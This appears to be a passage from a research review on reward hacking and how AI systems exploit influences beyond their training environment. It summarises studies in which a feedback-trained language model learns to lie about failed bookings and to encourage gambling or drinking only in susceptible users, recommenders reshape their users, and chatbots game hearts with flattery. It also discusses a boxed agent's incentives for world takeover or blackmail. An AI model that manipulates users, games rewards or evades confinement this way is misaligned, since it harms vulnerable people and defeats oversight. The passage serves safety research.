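Jose and Stastny found a similar pattern in a model's ethical opinions. They trained the model on documents claiming that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. Neither the documents nor learning to cheat had much effect on its ethical answers on its own, but together they made the model judge by consequences much more often. What a model has read can therefore affect what it learns from being rewarded for cheating.

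The experiment would also need a group trained to give bad advice, with no exploits involved, to show whether a change of persona is enough. Asking every group directly to find a flaw in the grader would separate models that can't find it from models that don't look. The researchers should also erase each model's memory between tasks, because a habit picked up during the test might otherwise look like one carried over from training. When *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) let models keep their memory from one game to the next, cheating tended to recur once it had started.

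The hardest part would be keeping knowledge of the flaw out of the model. A capable model that has never read about the flaw may still work it out from the library's code or from its similarity to real flaws. The researchers would have to check this by asking models that weren't trained on the documents to find the flaw, and choose one that these models almost never find.

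## Whether a harmful exploit has to be a new one

The case for narrowness depends on the assumption that a dangerous act on the outside world is usually new and has to work the first time. This is true of escaping from prison or robbing a bank vault, but harm can also come from a familiar act repeated many times. A cashier who gives each customer ten cents too little in change takes $5,000 a year if he serves 200 customers a day for 250 days. If a customer complains, he apologizes and hands over the coin. After a few months he may also have noticed that people with crying babies rarely count their change.

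The robber gets only one attempt, so being able to predict what the guards will do helps him a lot. The cashier can learn by trial and error, because he sees the result of every attempt and a failure does him almost no harm. An AI system that deals with many people is in a position similar to the cashier's. Suppose a chatbot holds 10 million conversations a day and encourages somebody to keep gambling in one of every 10,000. That makes 1,000 people a day, and the chatbot doesn't have to do anything it hasn't done before. If those people rate the conversations highly, training will reinforce the behaviour.

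Defenders of the narrow view can reply that slow harm leaves time to notice it and retrain the system, while a successful escape doesn't. This is a real difference, but the extra time only helps if somebody measures the harm.

### Changing the users instead of predicting them

A website's recommender, scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click, can raise its score by learning to predict better or by changing its users, for instance by driving away the ones who are hard to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a system causes in the distribution of its own future inputs. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts, but they regard changing the users in news recommendation as a form of cheating.

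An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the learner's score, and it is hidden if the learner acts as though it weren't there. A recommender that adjusts itself only to reduce its current error gets no credit for making next month's users more predictable, so that incentive normally stays hidden. Krueger and colleagues tested whether changing the training method could reveal it. They built two "unit tests", tiny environments in which a learner can improve its score either as intended or by changing what it will encounter later, and it fails if it does the second.

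In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. However, if its guess for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the error later, so it lowers the total error if that variance is larger than 0.25.

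In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward is

$$R_t = [\text{cooperated last step}] - \tfrac12\,[\text{cooperates now}] - \tfrac12$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Defecting always pays half a point more at the current step. But an agent that always defects gets −½ every time, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The agent observes nothing and consists of a single number that sets its probability of defecting. It learns only from the current reward, so it should learn to defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

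Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent's own objective hadn't changed, but the outer loop compared agents by the reward they were getting at the end of each interval. By then, agents that consistently cooperated were getting half a point more than those that consistently defected.

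Neither part of this system predicts anything, because a single number can't hold a model of the future and the outer loop only copies whatever scored well. The result resembles the evolved radio, except that here the agent's influence works through its own later inputs.

Q-learning, a standard model-free method, can fail the second test even without an outer loop. An agent that rarely changes its behaviour will usually have cooperated last time if it cooperates now, so it comes to associate cooperation with higher rewards. Q-learning failed this way in 10 of 30 runs, though only from starting conditions that the researchers had chosen to make the failure more likely.

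Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that when one learner sacrifices reward, the next to arrive gets the benefit. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its ordinary level in both tests, except with some combinations of small populations and short intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

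The third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Whenever the recommender put an article at the top, the visitor's type became more interested in that topic, and became more or less likely to return depending on how much it had already liked the topic. With the outer loop, 20 recommenders became accurate sooner, and both the mix of users and their interests changed faster. The site typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Recommenders with the outer loop had changed their users more than equally accurate ones without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below 60%. Context swapping didn't help here.

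The experiment shows that changing the training method can increase such a shift while the measure of success stays the same. It can't show that real recommenders change real people, because Krueger and colleagues wrote both effects into the simulation. They based their choice of effects partly on psychological research, such as the finding that people consider a claim more believable if they have seen it before, but they call the environment "an extremely crude representation of reality".

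### Singling out the susceptible

A cashier who shortchanges customers does best if he picks only those who won't notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training can teach a language model to be selective in the same way. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely, on the reactions of simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated each reply. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down, trained the model on both groups, and repeated the process.

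The model soon learned to please users. It told them their booking had succeeded when the booking system had failed. When simulated users described a temptation to drink, gamble or steal, it encouraged them to give in if they approved of encouragement. In a more realistic version of these therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to encourage those 2% while behaving properly with everyone else.

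In this version, the model could recognize susceptible users from a short profile, which described them as gullible or very dependent on the chatbot. To test whether it needed such an obvious description, Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with half of the users susceptible. In one experiment, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned that people who liked red would reward encouragement and people who liked blue wouldn't. It learned this faster than it had from profiles with words like "gullible", perhaps because a warning that someone is gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful. In another experiment, the conversations began identically, so the model could recognize susceptible users only from their later replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

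Whether this recognition already counts as a model of the users again depends on what "model" means. The colour rule works like the lion stamped on a lock. The system has an internal variable that tracks who is susceptible, so on the looser reading it represents them. An observer could also use the rule to predict that a user who likes red will rate encouragement above advice, but that prediction covers only two kinds of reply and one kind of result. The rule contains nothing about why these users approve, or what will happen to them after they follow the advice. If users who like blue became the susceptible ones instead, a system with only this rule would keep encouraging users who like red.

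Llama learned a lot about people in pretraining, so the experiment can't show that the system as a whole lacked a model of them. The researchers also let trained models write down their reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the models almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when they were willing to deceive the user. Williams and colleagues point out that such reasoning may not reflect what produces the reply, so it doesn't settle whether the model was planning to manipulate anyone.

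Without a cue, the rarity of susceptible users would offer some protection. Suppose the rates of 75% and 20% stayed the same when only 2% of users were susceptible. The model would then behave harmfully with about 13 ordinary users for every susceptible one, and the ordinary users' bad ratings would presumably train the behaviour away. With a reliable cue, the other 98% never see the behaviour, so they can't give it bad ratings.

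This is also a reason to doubt that people will notice slow harm in time. A model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety training data did little to stop the harmful replies, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

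### Evidence from live services

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and they were not typical users. Williams and colleagues set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how common it is. Later work on deployed systems confirms some of the elements involved.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta with users of its chatbot, who give a heart to about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and then trained the chatbot partly on its predictions. In a live comparison with at least a million prompts for each version, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with none. If the ordinary rate was one in a thousand, hearts rose from about 10 to 13 per 10,000 messages, which nobody would notice from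 a single conversation.

When training gave more weight to hearts, the chatbot began to write lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" whether or not they were useful. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so a warm farewell scores well. This looks like a small memorized exploit. Han and colleagues also found that the predicted hearts conflicted somewhat with safety, partly because people rarely reward even appropriate refusals. They didn't report whether the chatbot treated susceptible users differently.

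*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar problem, also with chatbots in real use. Models that predicted a thumbs-up favoured flattery, because users tend to give one at the end of a conversation, around "thank you" and "have a good night". After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training directly on these predictions and used them only to help rank candidate replies. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours over different periods, rather than a single reaction, so that developers can see which one a chatbot is gaming.

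There is some disagreement about whether live feedback makes the problem better or worse. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues that real users' feedback reflects their preferences, so training a video recommender on it should reduce reward hacking compared with training on a reward model. In live tests, training on feedback increased watch time by 0.61%, against 0.54% with the reward model. A reward model does add errors of its own. But people might watch more because the videos suit them better or because the recommender has changed what they want, and watch time doesn't distinguish between the two.

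To separate the two, researchers would have to measure effects on people as well as clicks. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both the manipulative cues a model uses and the changes in people's beliefs and behaviour, in conversations with participants in the United States, Britain and India, but it doesn't study training on feedback. Combining its measurements with an experiment like Meta's would be a much better test of what Williams and colleagues found in simulation.

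### An agent with nothing to gain outside

Armstrong's simulated patient was meant to confine the AI's goals to a room. If the designers also count on the AI knowing nothing about the outside, relying on its ignorance can fail in two ways. The AI may learn about the outside, or its training may reward it for using an outside influence it doesn't know about, as with the radio.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to remove the incentive instead. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, replies and gives it rewards. It works in episodes and maximizes only the reward in the current one. The operator can leave by pressing a button, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps get a reward of zero. The agent can affect the outside world only through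 the operator, after the door has opened. By then the episode's reward is fixed, so a plan to take over the world can't increase it.

This argument doesn't require the agent to be ignorant. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that an outside world exists, and they argue that even an omniscient agent would have no reason to influence it.

An agent that knows a lot but is wrong about one thing is harder to deal with. It might believe that its reward is whatever number ends up in a certain memory cell in the computer, rather than the number the operator gives. As long as nobody has tampered with the cell, both beliefs fit the agent's experience. But an agent with the wrong belief might trick the operator into starting something in the outside world that later alters the cell.

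Cohen and colleagues discourage such beliefs by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that treats the outside as frozen until the door opens needs less memory. Each additional unit of memory multiplies a model's initial weight by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is 0.01 and the dangerous model needs ten more units, it starts with $10^{-20}$ times the weight of an otherwise similar harmless one. Since the two make the same predictions about everything that happens, experience never changes their relative weights. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches zero.

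The proof assumes that the room keeps information in and that nobody has tampered with the computer. It also assumes that the true description of the world is among the models the agent considers, which makes the agent far too demanding to build. Finally, it assumes that any accurate model connecting the outside to the current reward needs more memory than the true one. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) offer some evidence for this last assumption in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. They compared successful agents on ten standard control tasks and found that larger tasks tended to need wider networks, from 8 units for a task with three variables to 1,600 for one with 24. They acknowledge that this test is very rough. It doesn't compare a task with the same task plus an outside world, and the network widths needed for two tasks with 24 variables differed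 by a factor of four.

The result also concerns only what happens eventually. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the agent will learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans for the world outside the room. They also consider blackmail, where the agent could threaten harm outside the room unless the operator rewards it. They think this would mostly fail, because the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing after he leaves the room.

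Krueger's experiments suggest another condition. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma optimized only its current reward, but selection across time still made it invest in the future. Suppose engineers ran 100 boxed agents and replaced the least successful ones every month with copies of the most successful. An agent whose advice happened to make its operator more generous in the next episode would have an advantage, although no agent aimed at this. The theorem covers one planning algorithm that nobody selects in this way. To get the same protection from a trained system, the designers would have to ensure that no part of the training process, including their own choice of which version to keep, rewards effects that carry over from one episode to the next.

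Removing an incentive doesn't prevent accidents. An operator could still leave with a harmful idea that the agent mentioned for some reason within the episode.

### Changing the dependency

These cases suggest that if designers suspect a behaviour exploits something outside the sandbox, they can test this by changing that outside influence between training runs and observing how the behaviour responds.

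Imagine that a program in Armstrong's room checks the simulated patient's health, and that checks which don't finish in time count as passed. An AI trained there learns to start so many chemical reactions that the checker can't keep up. The designers then repeat the training with a different rule, for example that unfinished checks count as failed, or that only a full memory can stop the checker. They should also stop the first AI's learning and put it under the new rule, because this tests something different from retraining.

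| What the behaviour does | In AIs trained under the new rule | In an AI trained before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Disappears | The old rule was what rewarded it | The AI reacts to some sign of which rule applies |
| Persists | Something else rewards it as well | It is a habit, or the AI can't tell that the rule has changed |
| Adjusts to fit | Training has followed the influence, with or without a model | The AI tracks the influence, or tries things until one works |

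A newly trained AI that fills the memory instead of starting reactions doesn't necessarily understand the checker. Selection would produce the same change in a system with no understanding, just as it adapted a population of circuits to a new region of the chip. The already trained AI is more informative. If it has seen only a description of a new rule and fills the memory on its first attempt, it has very probably predicted the result. If it succeeds only after several failures, it may just have a habit of trying things.

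Context swapping is close to the first comparison, since it cuts the link between what a learner does and what it later receives. In the unit tests, swapping made the behaviour nearly vanish, which is good evidence that the learner had been rewarded for it through that link. The test can mislead, as with the news site, because copies of the site became different during training. Moving a recommender between copies therefore also changed which articles suited its users, and the swapping mainly hampered learning.

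The favourite-colour experiment would suit the second comparison well. Researchers could test the trained model on users who like red but make clear in conversation that they want honest advice. A model that still encouraged them would be relying on the colour, while one that didn't would be using something it had learned about people, in this training or before it.

One run is not enough, because training depends on chance. The Q-learning agent failed in a third of its runs, and at that rate five runs would all look safe about 13% of the time. Designers can also deliberately vary only the influences they have thought of. Moving the simulation to a different kind of computer, with a separately written scoring program, would change many influences at once, including some that nobody has listed. If the behaviour then disappeared, the designers would know it had depended on something outside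 the room, but they would still have to find out what.
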